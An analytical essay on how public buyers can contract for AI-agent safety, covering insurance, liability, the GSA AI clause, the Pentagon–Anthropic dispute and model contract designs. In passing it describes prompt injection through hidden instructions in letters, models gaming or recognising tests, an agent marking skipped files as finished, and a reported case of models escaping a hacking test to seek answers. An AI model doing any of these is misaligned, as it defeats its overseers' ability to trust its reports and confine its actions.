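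With a performance bond, an outside company called a surety pays the buyer if the seller fails to perform, then tries to recover the money from the seller. US law has required such bonds on most federal construction contracts since 1935. Sureties commonly charge builders about 1 to 3 percent of the contract price, but they know far more about builders than about AI agents. The agency would still have to prove a breach.

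The best evidence on the effects of such requirements comes from Texas, which in the early 2000s made oil and gas producers post bonds or similar security. The economist Judson Boomhower found in 2019 that small producers' environmental records improved substantially and their output fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. The requirement changed producers' behaviour as well as shifting costs, but spills and abandoned wells are much more common than the disasters that worry the agency.

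Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that minimum asset requirements can shut out firms that ought to take part. For example, a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage at worst but only $100,000 on average. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude an owner who could easily pay the $100,000. An agency that set such a requirement might likewise end up with safer sellers but fewer of them, which would make it harder to replace a bad one.

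### Warranties and indemnities

AI developers' contracts typically contain no performance warranty, according to a broker's analysis that CSIS cites. Some insurers sell one instead. Under Munich Re's aiSure, sold since 2018, the insurer and customer agree on an accuracy or error rate for a particular system, and Munich Re pays if the system does worse. The benefits agency could insure its audited accuracy this way, but it can already write accuracy into the contract. It lacks protection against hidden instructions.

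Indemnities from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google protect customers from intellectual property claims, such as a lawsuit over copied text. CSIS notes that they do not cover injury, discrimination, defamation, or fraud and cyberattacks carried out with AI, and that the usual 12-month cap still applies to these harms. The indemnity would therefore not cover a claim by someone wrongly refused benefits because of bias.

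A generous indemnity also protects the buyer only if the seller can pay it. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing disclosed uncapped indemnities, and that the company's insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion settlement.

### Turning a rare disaster into a yearly bill

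Insurance could solve the problem that five years without a disaster reveal little about a seller's care, because the seller pays premiums every year. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 million, and a fair premium is $4 million a year for a careless seller and $2 million for a careful one. If the insurer can tell them apart, a seller saves $2 million in premiums by spending $1 million on care. If it can't, both pay the same premium, and a fully insured seller has no financial reason to take care. Shavell proved both results in 1986. Compulsory insurance can therefore make sellers more careless than when they risked only their own assets.

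Few poorly capitalised sellers would buy this cover voluntarily. A careful seller with assets of $30 million expects to lose $300,000 a year to disasters, so most of a $2 million premium would pay to protect other people.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers can reduce harm if firms were too careless to begin with and the insurers monitor them well. Trout expects the largest benefit for catastrophes that hit outsiders, since customers already punish companies for faulty products. He proposes requiring the leading AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through one specialised insurer that they own together, and barring each developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and could gain from such a rule, although it did not fund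 the research.

The graded premiums that US nuclear plants pay offer some support for using insurance to reward safety. Cyber insurance is a worse precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff concluded in 2025 that it largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements, and enforced them inconsistently. By reimbursing ransoms, they arguably helped finance the attackers. An AI insurer would face the same competition and would have to check properties that are harder to observe than a company's passwords and backups.

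### What insurers would cover in 2026

Most ordinary business insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI, but insurers have begun to exclude it. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. These remove bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, from general liability policies, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). CSIS reports that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April.

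An insurer that has permission to use an exclusion might not use it, and AIG said it had no current plans to apply its own. A lawyer told Jergler that nobody would know how widely insurers had adopted the exclusions until policies came up for renewal. In November, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reported Erin Kenneally's view that insurers were excluding AI from policies faster than they were adding cover for it. Kenneally's company aims to sell insurers the evidence they would need to price AI risk, so it benefits if they think they lack that evidence. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since insurers were already paying some claims under existing policies.

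The standard exclusions matter less to the benefits agency than their publicity suggests, because a wrongly refused benefit is mainly a financial loss, which general liability policies don't usually cover anyway. The agency should look at the seller's professional liability (errors and omissions) policy. W. R. Berkley and some other insurers have introduced "absolute" AI exclusions there too, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a mere allegation that AI was involved could put the cover in doubt.

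Specialist insurers cover AI failures, but for less than $100 million. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer for problems such as invented answers and poor performance, and AIUC offers up to $50 million. OpenAI had reportedly obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks by October 2025.

Safety practice already affects who can buy some of these policies. AIUC insures only AI agents certified against its own standard, with outside tests every quarter. Armilla requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. Beazley asks customers how they govern their AI before covering them.

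It is much less clear that safer sellers pay lower premiums. The broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers did not model or price AI risks. CSIS suggests that a state insurance commissioner could encourage discounts for independently verified systems, which implies that such discounts are not yet common. A discount for good cybersecurity would be a poor substitute, since Hinton reports that standard security controls did not help in 92 percent of AI incidents.

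Insurers also worry that one fault in a widely used model could harm thousands of customers at once. If 1,000 customers of the same model each had $50 million of cover, a shared failure could cost insurers up to $50 billion. Anthropic warned in its filing that a catastrophe could exceed the insurance industry's capacity. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes coverage limits in the billions as achievable by 2030, but only if the industry coordinates.

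One plan copies the arrangement for US nuclear plants. In the version CSIS describes, private insurance would cover about the first $500 million of losses, a pool of tens of billions of dollars funded by the AI industry would cover the next layer, and the government would pay only for losses above that. Because developers would share the pool, each would have a reason to care about its competitors' safety, as nuclear utilities do.

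### Charging for near misses

Even a very large company can't pay damages beyond the point of bankruptcy. An essay in Noema points out that an AI developer whose system killed a million people would already be bankrupt, so it has no financial reason to worry about killing more. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes charging developers for that risk earlier, by having courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been a catastrophe. Those damages would reflect the catastrophe that the developer could not have paid for.

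Suppose the agency's seller has ten near misses for every disaster, and that care lowers the yearly probability of a near miss from 20 percent to 10 percent. A penalty of $10 million per near miss then gives the seller the same incentive to take care as a penalty of $100 million per disaster, and it fits under a $20 million cap on liability.

The calculation assumes that the care that prevents small incidents also prevents the catastrophe. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil agreed that companies might eliminate the warning signs without doing much about the catastrophe. The proposed remedy is to charge most for the incidents whose prevention would most reduce the larger risk, but a court would find it hard to judge which incidents those are. Weil also concedes that the scheme can't deter a disaster that is unlikely to be preceded by smaller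 incidents. A misaligned model that behaved well until it could do serious harm might cause such a disaster.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability mainly as a "gap-filler" until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability addresses the core problem directly. This dispute is less pressing for the buying agency, which has to sign a contract under whatever law exists.

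Near misses are also easy to hide. If only one concealed case in ten came to light, Kaplow and Shavell's rule would require a $100 million penalty for concealment, which is the sum the scheme was meant to avoid. Near-miss penalties are therefore most practical for incidents that outsiders notice.

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in five days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. CSIS reports that the models stole nothing and touched no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI to rely on, but asked it for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million in computing power for shared defences. OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its report.

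The benefits agency could not just write Weil's punitive damages into its contract. American courts generally refuse to enforce a clause that sets damages far above any reasonable estimate of the loss, and a near miss may cause almost no loss. The agency could instead make the seller forfeit its performance fee after a near miss, which is easier to defend because the seller has not yet earned the money. The seller would then lose $2 million, a fifth of the $10 million that the example requires.

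## What do AI contracts require today?

A contract that made the seller forfeit its fee after a near miss would be unusual. The US government's standard AI clause, the European Union's model clauses and the common terms for AI customer service require the seller to make an effort or provide information, or let the buyer end the contract. None of them raises the seller's pay for a safer system, although a confidential contract might.

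### The federal AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the US government can use. Its AI clause, 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19, 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause covers purchases in which a large language model is a material feature and handles government data. These include chatbots and AI agents, so the clause would cover the benefits agency's system if the agency bought it through GSA. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing rules, which let it act before the formal rulemaking that still has to follow.

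| Kind of term | What the clause provides |
|---|---|
| Payment for safety | Nothing |
| Effort | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Information | Notice within seven days of identifying a change that weakens safeguards, and within 72 hours of a material violation; a summary of an AI agent's recorded steps |
| Testing | The government may run its own assessments; the seller makes reasonable efforts to offer a trial of any replacement model |
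| Leaving | The government may suspend use at any time; after terminating for cause, it can recover decommissioning costs of up to 25 percent of the affected order |

The accuracy term requires reasonable effort from the seller but doesn't guarantee accurate results. If the AI agent misstated the benefit rules in one letter out of 20, the agency would have to show that a reasonable seller would have done more to prevent it. The wording Will (2026) quotes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* also covers only prompts "seeking factual information or analysis", so an AI agent that obeyed instructions hidden in a medical letter would not clearly breach the term.

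The right to test is much stronger. The government may assess the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", so the benefits agency could test the system with its own letters containing hidden instructions. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the right applies to the system as configured for its users, so a buyer learns more than from a demonstration on a separate copy. The seller must make best efforts to supply the testing tools. The agency could suspend the system after a bad result, but the seller earns nothing extra for a good one.

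The seven-day deadline for reporting weaker safeguards runs from the day the seller identifies the problem. Like other deadlines that run from discovery, it gives the seller no reason to look for problems. The notice also comes after the change, when the weaker system may already be handling claims.

Before a planned replacement, the clause requires the seller to make reasonable efforts to give the buyer access to the new model alongside the old one for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The benefits agency receives about 8,200 claims in 15 days. Even if the new model handled all of them without a serious error, the agency could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 2,700. It could also run older claims through the new model, but its auditors would still have to check the results.

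A seller who builds on another company's model may be unable to offer even that much time. If the developer withdraws the model, the seller only has to tell the agency within five business days of hearing and make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. Zava gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic told developers on September 30, 2026 that it would retire the model on November 30.

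The clause also requires the seller to give the buyer a summary of the steps the system recorded, such as which sources it retrieved and which model handled a request. The clause describes this summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That warning is sensible, because the summary could show that the AI agent opened a file and approved the claim, but not whether it approved the claim for the right reason.

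The seller's loss from a suspension depends on how the buyer pays. In October 2026 GSA obtained a 40 percent discount on usage-based prices for Anthropic's Claude models, with no minimum purchase, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. Under such terms, a buyer who stops using the model stops paying. The benefits agency pays a fixed $18 million, so it would need a separate term to stop payment during a suspension.

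The charge for decommissioning is a weak incentive. On a $20 million order, the seller would owe at most $5 million, and only for the reasonable cost of removing the system, not for harm to claimants. If careless work raised the chance of such a termination by two percentage points, the charge would add at most $100,000 to the seller's expected costs. The seller would usually lose more from losing the order than from paying the charge.

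### What sellers objected to

GSA published two drafts before the final clause. The March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was short and broad in scope. The June draft was longer and narrower, but stricter on accuracy.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | Seller must ensure it | "Reasonable efforts" |
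| Political neutrality | Required, with diversity, equity and inclusion named as a "dogma" | Required, without the example | List of principles gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Notice of a breach | No general duty | Within 72 hours, for any known breach | Within 72 hours, for material violations |
| Suspension | Until the seller deals with the problem | The same | At any time |
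| Decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap for the contracting officer to fill in | 25 percent of the affected order |
| Companies behind the seller | Seller answers for all of them | Seller uses due diligence and passes on duties by role | Seller uses best efforts to vet them and passes on duties only to those that handle government data |

Sellers objected most clearly to the demand that a model "must be truthful". The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause* (2026) that no available model can guarantee accurate answers. If so, every seller would have been in breach almost immediately, and officials could have chosen which ones to punish. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts, and GSA moved toward that standard. It could instead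 have set a maximum error rate and measured it with its own tests, which would have been demanding but possible to meet.

The Coalition also complained that a duty to report every known breach would overwhelm officials with notices about paperwork, and that bidders could not price a liability whose cap was blank. Both complaints were reasonable. A seller facing an unknown liability will charge more or decline to bid, and neither makes the system safer. The final clause addresses both complaints without giving up much protection.

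The harder dispute was over who should answer for a model that the seller did not build. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, whose software platform runs other companies' models, called it "fundamentally flawed and irrational" to hold it responsible for models it did not control. Palantir urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia raised the opposite problem, that the draft would impose duties on publishers of open models who might never receive government data. The Coalition added that large developers sell on standard terms and do not sign special commitments for each contractor's customers.

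Nvidia proposed that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely adopts this principle. It works well for privacy, since only a company that holds the data can leak it, but less well for alignment, which depends heavily on how the developer trained the model. If a contractor downloads an open model and runs it on its own servers for the benefits agency, the developer never handles the claims data, so it appears to owe nothing under the clause. The contractor must use best efforts to vet its subcontractors, but it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

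The Coalition suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the leading developers and publish a list of the developers that accept them. A small contractor has almost no chance of getting a developer to promise anything about training, but a developer might concede something to GSA to keep its access to the whole federal market.

### Two memos from the White House budget office

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-25-22, which encourages federal agencies to pay for results when they buy AI. It recommends performance-based methods, such as stating objectives instead of prescribing technical steps and planning in advance how to check quality, and it mentions contract incentives. The Coalition quoted the memo's instruction that the government "must communicate clear and specific requirements" and thought GSA's draft failed to do this.

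The memo lets agencies choose which results to reward. An agency could lawfully offer a fee for resisting hidden instructions, but rewarding speed would be easier. Because the memo encourages performance-based buying without specifying how to measure safety, it may strengthen vendors' incentives to shift effort away from safety.

A different policy shaped the terms on how models behave. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. He also ordered agencies to charge sellers for decommissioning if the agency terminated a contract because the seller broke these terms and did not fix the problem in time. In December, the budget office issued guidance that required sellers to provide more documentation and agencies to revise their purchasing policies, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues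 Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes.

This history explains why GSA's drafts made the seller owe decommissioning costs only if the government terminated the contract over the accuracy and neutrality principles. The seller could have owed these costs if its AI agent had a partisan slant, but might not have if the agent approved fraudulent claims. Both drafts also required the seller to report security incidents within 72 hours, but they took the definition of an incident from a cybersecurity law. The Coalition noted that the June draft did not define AI incidents separately. If the AI agent skipped difficult files and recorded them as finished, the seller could argue that it had nothing to report because nobody had attacked the system.

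Neutrality was also the hardest of these terms to apply. The Coalition said that words such as "neutral" and "ideological dogmas" had no objective test. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the removal of most of the wording (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). But the executive order remains in force, and sellers must still provide documents about the principles on request.

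Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, supported testing models for bias but worried that officials could use "unsolicited ideological content" to exclude sellers whose models gave answers they disliked. Because the list of factors is open-ended, a careful agency can test for a new kind of attack, but a partisan agency can also test for views it dislikes. An agency could limit this risk by telling sellers which properties it will test while keeping the individual questions secret.

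### When the buyer rejects the seller's limits

So far the buyer has wanted more safety than the seller would provide unprompted, but in early 2026 the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on Claude than Anthropic did. The Pentagon had signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Anthropic would not let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes" and gave Anthropic a deadline in late February to agree, but the company refused.

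Pentagon officials said they did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but they objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces could do. They argued that Congress, the courts and the department's own rules already set limits, and that a commander could not depend on a tool whose supplier might object during an operation. This argument about control rights is serious because a buyer that has built its work around a system is vulnerable if the seller can interpret the limits, and because the public can vote out a government but not a company's managers.

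Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with the technology. The government can lawfully buy large amounts of scattered information about people, and AI can combine it into detailed profiles at a scale lawmakers did not foresee. The company also said that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without human involvement. Its engineers were well placed to judge this kind of robustness. Anthropic accepted many other military uses.

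About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* mentions this order as the background to GSA's March draft. The Pentagon also labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic sued. In March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

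OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline. The company said that the agreement allowed use for all lawful purposes but referred to existing laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that OpenAI would keep control of its safety software. OpenAI and Anthropic described similar concerns but wanted different terms. Anthropic wanted a prohibition that would hold even if the law changed or allowed more than Anthropic expected. OpenAI relied more on existing law and technical safeguards, so the Pentagon did not have to accept a supplier's veto. Outsiders cannot tell how much the protections differ in practice without seeing the full contracts.

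GSA's March draft would have applied the Pentagon's position to ordinary federal purchases. It gave the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the seller's "discretionary policies". Sellers did not have to retrain their models, so refusals learned in training could remain, but sellers could hardly have enforced their own rules of use. The draft also required notice of any change that weakened safety guardrails affecting lawful use. In June, GSA dropped the ban on refusals and replaced the broad licence with one limited to the purposes of each contract, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

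By October 27, when GSA expanded its agreement with Anthropic, federal agencies could buy Claude at a discount. This price agreement does not settle the central question of the dispute, which is whether a supplier may restrict military use.

The case shows that paying for safety assumes the buyer wants it. The benefits agency wants an AI agent that resists hidden instructions because the agency itself would pay for the fraudulent claims. People who might be watched or attacked are not parties to a defence contract, so their interests count only if the buyer, the seller or the law protects them. Other sellers will also have noticed that Anthropic risked a contract worth up to $200 million, and much other business, by insisting on its limits. A safety bonus of the size discussed so far could not offset such a loss.

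### Europe's model clauses

European public buyers can start from a much fuller list of safety duties. A network of buyers supported by the European Commission published the current version of its model AI clauses in March 2025, building on clauses Amsterdam had written for its own purchases. The clauses come in a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for others. The Act classes as high-risk any system that helps decide who receives essential public benefits, so the benefits agency would need the full version if it were in Europe.

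Under the full version, the seller must manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The seller must also keep technical documents and logs, make human oversight possible, and cooperate with audits. It also promises an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which goes further than GSA's accuracy term because that term does not mention robustness.

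"Appropriate" is still vague, so the clauses have the parties describe the accuracy levels and protective measures in annexes. The benefits agency could write that an independent tester will send 500 new letters with hidden instructions each quarter, and that the system may obey the instructions in no more than five. If it wrote only "industry-standard protection", it would again have to argue about what a reasonable seller does. The model clauses make drafting easier by supplying the headings, but the buyer still needs someone who knows what to write under them.

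The clauses also leave price, payment and liability to the main contract. A European buyer could attach a bonus or a deduction to any of the annexes, but the clauses contain neither. They are voluntary, so a seller with enough bargaining power can decline them.

### Paying per resolved case

Private companies have gone further than governments in paying AI sellers by results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, introduced its AI agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. Salesforce began selling a rival product in 2024 at $2 per conversation, whether or not the product solved the customer's problem. A price per resolution moves some of the risk of poor performance to the seller, who earns nothing when a human has to take over.

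Much then depends on what counts as resolved. Intercom's definition has included conversations in which the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk, a competitor, has waited for 72 hours without activity and then had a language model judge whether the AI agent dealt with the request.

Suppose an AI agent has 1,000 conversations. It solves 500 problems, passes 300 to staff, and 200 people give up and leave without saying so. If silence counts as success, the seller bills for 700 resolutions at $0.99 each and receives $693. If the buyer could identify the 500 real solutions, it would pay $495. The seller earns the extra $198 from people it failed to help, and it could earn more by making the button for a human harder to find. This incentive isn't evidence that any seller has done so, and buyers often control how customers reach their staff. Refusing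 to count silence would be unfair to the seller, because satisfied customers rarely say that their problem was solved.

A buyer can let silence count at first and charge the seller if the person comes back. Let f be the price per resolution and ρ the share of wrongly closed cases that return within the agreed period. For each returned case, the seller refunds f and pays a penalty k. Closing a case wrongly then costs the seller more than it earns, on average, if

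**k > f·(1 − ρ)/ρ**

At 99 cents, the penalty must exceed $3.96 if one in five wrongly closed cases returns, and $48.51 if only one in 50 does. A small penalty might be enough for an online shop, since a customer who is still missing a parcel will usually write again. It would not be enough for the benefits agency, because a claimant whom the AI agent wrongly refuses may not know the decision was wrong, may be too ill to appeal, or may win an appeal only after the period has ended.

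Zendesk's approach helps with this because it is based on the conversation as well as the customer's silence. But the seller's own software then determines what the seller earns, so the buyer should have its own staff check a random sample. The staff would also need to look at the whole file, since an AI agent can give a polite and complete answer that is wrong.

The agency worries most about hidden instructions that get someone a benefit they are not entitled to, and even a perfect record of complaints would not include these attacks. The case closes quickly and the satisfied claimant will never reopen it, so ρ is zero, and a penalty on returned cases, however large, gives the seller no reason to prevent the fraud.

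## What would a contract built from these parts look like?

Suppose the benefits agency now drafts its own contract. No buyer has tried this combination of terms, and most of the figures are invented, so the draft illustrates the reasoning and is not a template.

The agency scores the AI agent's output, meaning its speed and audited accuracy, from 0 to 100 percent. To test safety, an outside tester sends the agent 500 new letters containing hidden instructions every six months. The agent passes if it obeys the instructions in no more than five letters. Half of the $2 million fee depends on the results from each six-month period.

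### Three formulas for the same fee

| Formula | Full output, fails the safety test | Full output, passes | 80 percent output, passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score: 90 percent output, 10 percent safety | $1.8 million | $2 million | $1.64 million |
| Safety gate: the whole fee depends on output, but only a seller that passes receives it | Nothing | $2 million | $1.6 million |
| Safety gate with a weak output bonus: $1.5 million for passing, plus up to $0.5 million for output | Nothing | $2 million | $1.9 million |

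A system that obeys 2 percent of new hidden instructions passes the test about 7 percent of the time, and one that obeys 0.5 percent passes 96 percent of the time. Suppose cutting the rate from 2 percent to 0.5 percent takes security work that costs the seller $300,000 a year. Under the weighted score, the higher chance of passing is worth only about $179,000 a year, so a seller that cares only about money skips the work. Under either gate, that higher chance is worth $1.79 million at full output.

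The agency could repair the weighted score by raising the safety weight to 17 percent, just enough to cover the cost of the work. But it doesn't know that cost, and a gate leaves much more room for error. Theory also supports a gate when the buyer needs both tasks done and the seller would rather specialise. MacDonald and Marx (2001), in *Adverse Specialization*, found that the best contract then gives large rewards only for success at several tasks.

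However, a careless seller would also gain $1.79 million by obtaining the letters in advance. The gate makes cheating ten times as profitable as under the weighted score, so the agency needs a tester the seller can't influence. The gate also penalizes unlucky sellers. A system that obeys 0.5 percent of hidden instructions, half the limit, still fails about one half-year in 24, which costs its seller up to $1 million.

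Once a seller meets the threshold, its incentive to improve soon disappears. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) prove that sellers facing only a threshold do exactly enough to meet it. Because the result of the agency's test depends partly on luck, its seller would try to beat the threshold by some margin and then stop improving. Halving the rate again, from 0.5 to 0.25 percent, is worth only $80,000 a year.

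Bornstein and colleagues propose pairing the sellers that meet the threshold and paying a premium to the safer one in each pair. Suppose a seller is equally likely to value the premium at any amount between zero and $500,000. Under the paper's formula, the seller that values it most would spend $250,000 beyond the cost of meeting the threshold, and the average seller would spend about $83,000 beyond it. An agency with one seller can't run such a contest, but a central purchasing office could. The proof assumes that a single score captures safety and that a higher score always costs more to reach. If a seller can train for the test, its score no longer reliably reflects real safety.

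The weak output bonus makes it less expensive for the seller to do safety work that the test doesn't cover. If the seller moves engineers to that work and its output score falls by 20 points, it loses $400,000 under the plain gate but only $100,000 with the weak bonus. The drawback for the agency is somewhat slower drafts.

A gate can also stop working suddenly, a fragility Bond and Gomes found in multitask contracts. Suppose that, after a new kind of attack appears, the system obeys 2 percent of the letters with the security work and 3 percent without it. The work then raises the chance of passing by only six percentage points, worth $125,000, so the seller stops doing it just as attacks get worse. The agency should keep the right to reset the threshold between half-years, although sellers will then argue that every new attack is exceptional.

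### The other terms

The agency chooses the gate with the weak output bonus and adds six terms.

| Term | Problem it addresses | Cost to the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A separate firm looks for faults for a flat fee | Fault-finding competes with output, and the seller would be grading itself | $400,000 a year |
| The seller never sees the tests in advance | Training on known attacks | New letters every half-year (in the $400,000), and results that are harder to compare over time |
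| No deduction for incidents the seller reports promptly; loss of all unpaid fees for concealing one | Hidden incidents | The agency gives up penalties for admitted failures |
| The agency pays half of each fee two years late | Failures that surface slowly | About $170,000 a year in a higher price, if the seller's capital costs 10 percent |
| The agency may suspend the service, and payment for it, without proving fault | Harm that continues while the parties argue | $500,000 a year to keep a second seller ready, plus whatever the first charges for the risk |
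| A board decides on renewal by its own judgment | Conduct the contract can't describe | Staff time, and the risk of generous or biased decisions |

These terms cost about $1.1 million a year, more than half the fee. The agency could take the money from the fee, since $336,000 would be enough to make the tested security work worthwhile. But a smaller fee would weaken the penalty for concealment, because the seller would have less to lose.

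Delaying payment strengthens that penalty. After two years, the agency holds $1 million from each of the previous two fees as well as the current $2 million, so the seller could lose $4 million. The contract should say that the seller earns this money only when the delay ends, which makes forfeiture easier to enforce.

The other two threats, suspension and non-renewal, are also large. At $18 million a year, a two-week suspension costs the seller about $690,000. If the seller makes a 10 percent profit on the fixed price, a four-year renewal is worth $7.2 million, more than all the money the agency can withhold. Past award-fee boards were generous, so the renewal board could let the contract end by default and require written reasons for extending it.

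### A careful seller, a tuner and a gambler

Suppose three kinds of seller could win this contract. The careful seller does the $300,000 of security work and also spends $1 million a year on precautions that lower the yearly risk of a disaster from 2 to 1 percent. The precautions take engineers away from output, which falls to 80 percent. The tuner spends $100,000 training its model against published attacks. Its system obeys 0.5 percent of those but 2 percent of new ones. The gambler does the security work, because the agency tests for it, but skips the precautions. The tuner and the gambler reach full output.

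| | Careful seller | Tuner | Gambler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on safety | $1.3 million | $0.1 million | $0.3 million |
| Average fee: weighted score, unseen tests | $1.63 million | $1.81 million | $1.99 million |
| Average fee: draft contract, published tests | $1.82 million | $1.92 million | $1.92 million |
| Average fee: draft contract, unseen tests | $1.82 million | $0.13 million | $1.92 million |
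| Left from the last fee after safety spending | $0.52 million | $0.03 million | $1.62 million |

These are averages for years without a disaster, and they ignore the delay in payment. The tuner loses nearly the whole fee because of the unseen tests, but the gambler still does best. A disaster would cost the gambler the $4 million in unpaid fees, up to $20 million in damages if the contract caps them at a year's price, and the $7.2 million renewal. Skipping the precautions saves the gambler $1 million but adds one percentage point to the yearly chance of these losses, which costs about $310,000 a year on average.

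Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, studied people who choose both how hard to work and how much risk to take. They found that, under general conditions, the best contract pays a fixed sum if the return exceeds a threshold. The agency's gate is similar, and it gives the seller no reason to chase spectacular results. But the gambler skips a precaution only to save money, and in 98 years out of 100 its results look the same as if it had taken the precaution.

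An inspector could check for the precautions. If the seller stood to lose $4 million, a one-in-four chance of an inspection would be enough to make skipping them unprofitable. The chance would have to be one in two if the seller could lose only the current fee. Inspection works only for precautions that the agency thought to name in the contract and that an inspector can recognise.

Some other conduct goes unpunished. After a few rounds, a tuner may learn the tester's habits and train for them. A seller whose model recognises tests may collect the full fee without knowing that the model behaves differently in use. A seller could also neglect harms to claimants that neither the tester nor the auditors look for.

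### A flat price for a well-chosen seller

If no affordable fee changes what the gambler does, the agency could try to avoid hiring a gambler. It would drop the fee, pay a flat $20 million and spend its effort on choosing a seller that takes care for its own reasons. A flat price doesn't interfere with that care, and it leaves no score to manipulate.

Suppose half the bidders are careful and half are gamblers, and a thorough review passes 90 percent of the careful ones and 50 percent of the gamblers. A bidder that passes then has a 64 percent chance of being careful. If a disaster costs $200 million, the review is worth about $290,000 a year to the agency, or $1.4 million over a five-year contract. The agency would also have to stop choosing by price, because gamblers save $1 million a year on precautions and can bid lower.

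Buyers of other goods get help with this kind of review. Royall (2025), in *Cities Need a New Model for Incentivizing Responsible AI*, points out that accredited independent laboratories test many products before governments buy them, and that AI had no comparable system. Illinois has since passed the first state requirement for yearly independent audits of the most advanced models, according to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026). A buyer would learn more from such audits about the developer than about the system it is buying.

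The flat price is weakest after signing, when the seller can cut corners and lose nothing until renewal. It makes sense to use the gate to pay for resistance to hidden instructions, because the agency can test that cheaply and repeatedly. It can't test care against rare disasters the same way, so selecting a good seller will probably achieve more there than any bonus the agency can afford.

### Paying only for outcomes

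A buyer could instead drop the tests and make the seller's pay depend on the results. Yoo and Giannetti, in *Ethical AI Systems and Shared Accountability*, model a user who can't observe how much effort a developer puts into alignment. The developer receives the full value of the outcome minus a fixed sum called the "alignment price". If the developer doesn't mind risk, it chooses the same effort as it would if the user could see everything.

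Suppose the agency's service is worth $40 million a year, less $200 million in a year with a disaster. A seller that receives the full value gains an average of $2 million a year from the $1 million precautions, so even the gambler would take them. This is the only design that achieves that without a gate, secret letters or a theory of which precautions matter.

But in a disaster year the seller would owe the agency $160 million plus the fixed sum. Under the usual $20 million cap on liability, the seller would skip the precautions. The outcome also has to be visible, because the seller receives full value for a false claim that nobody discovers.

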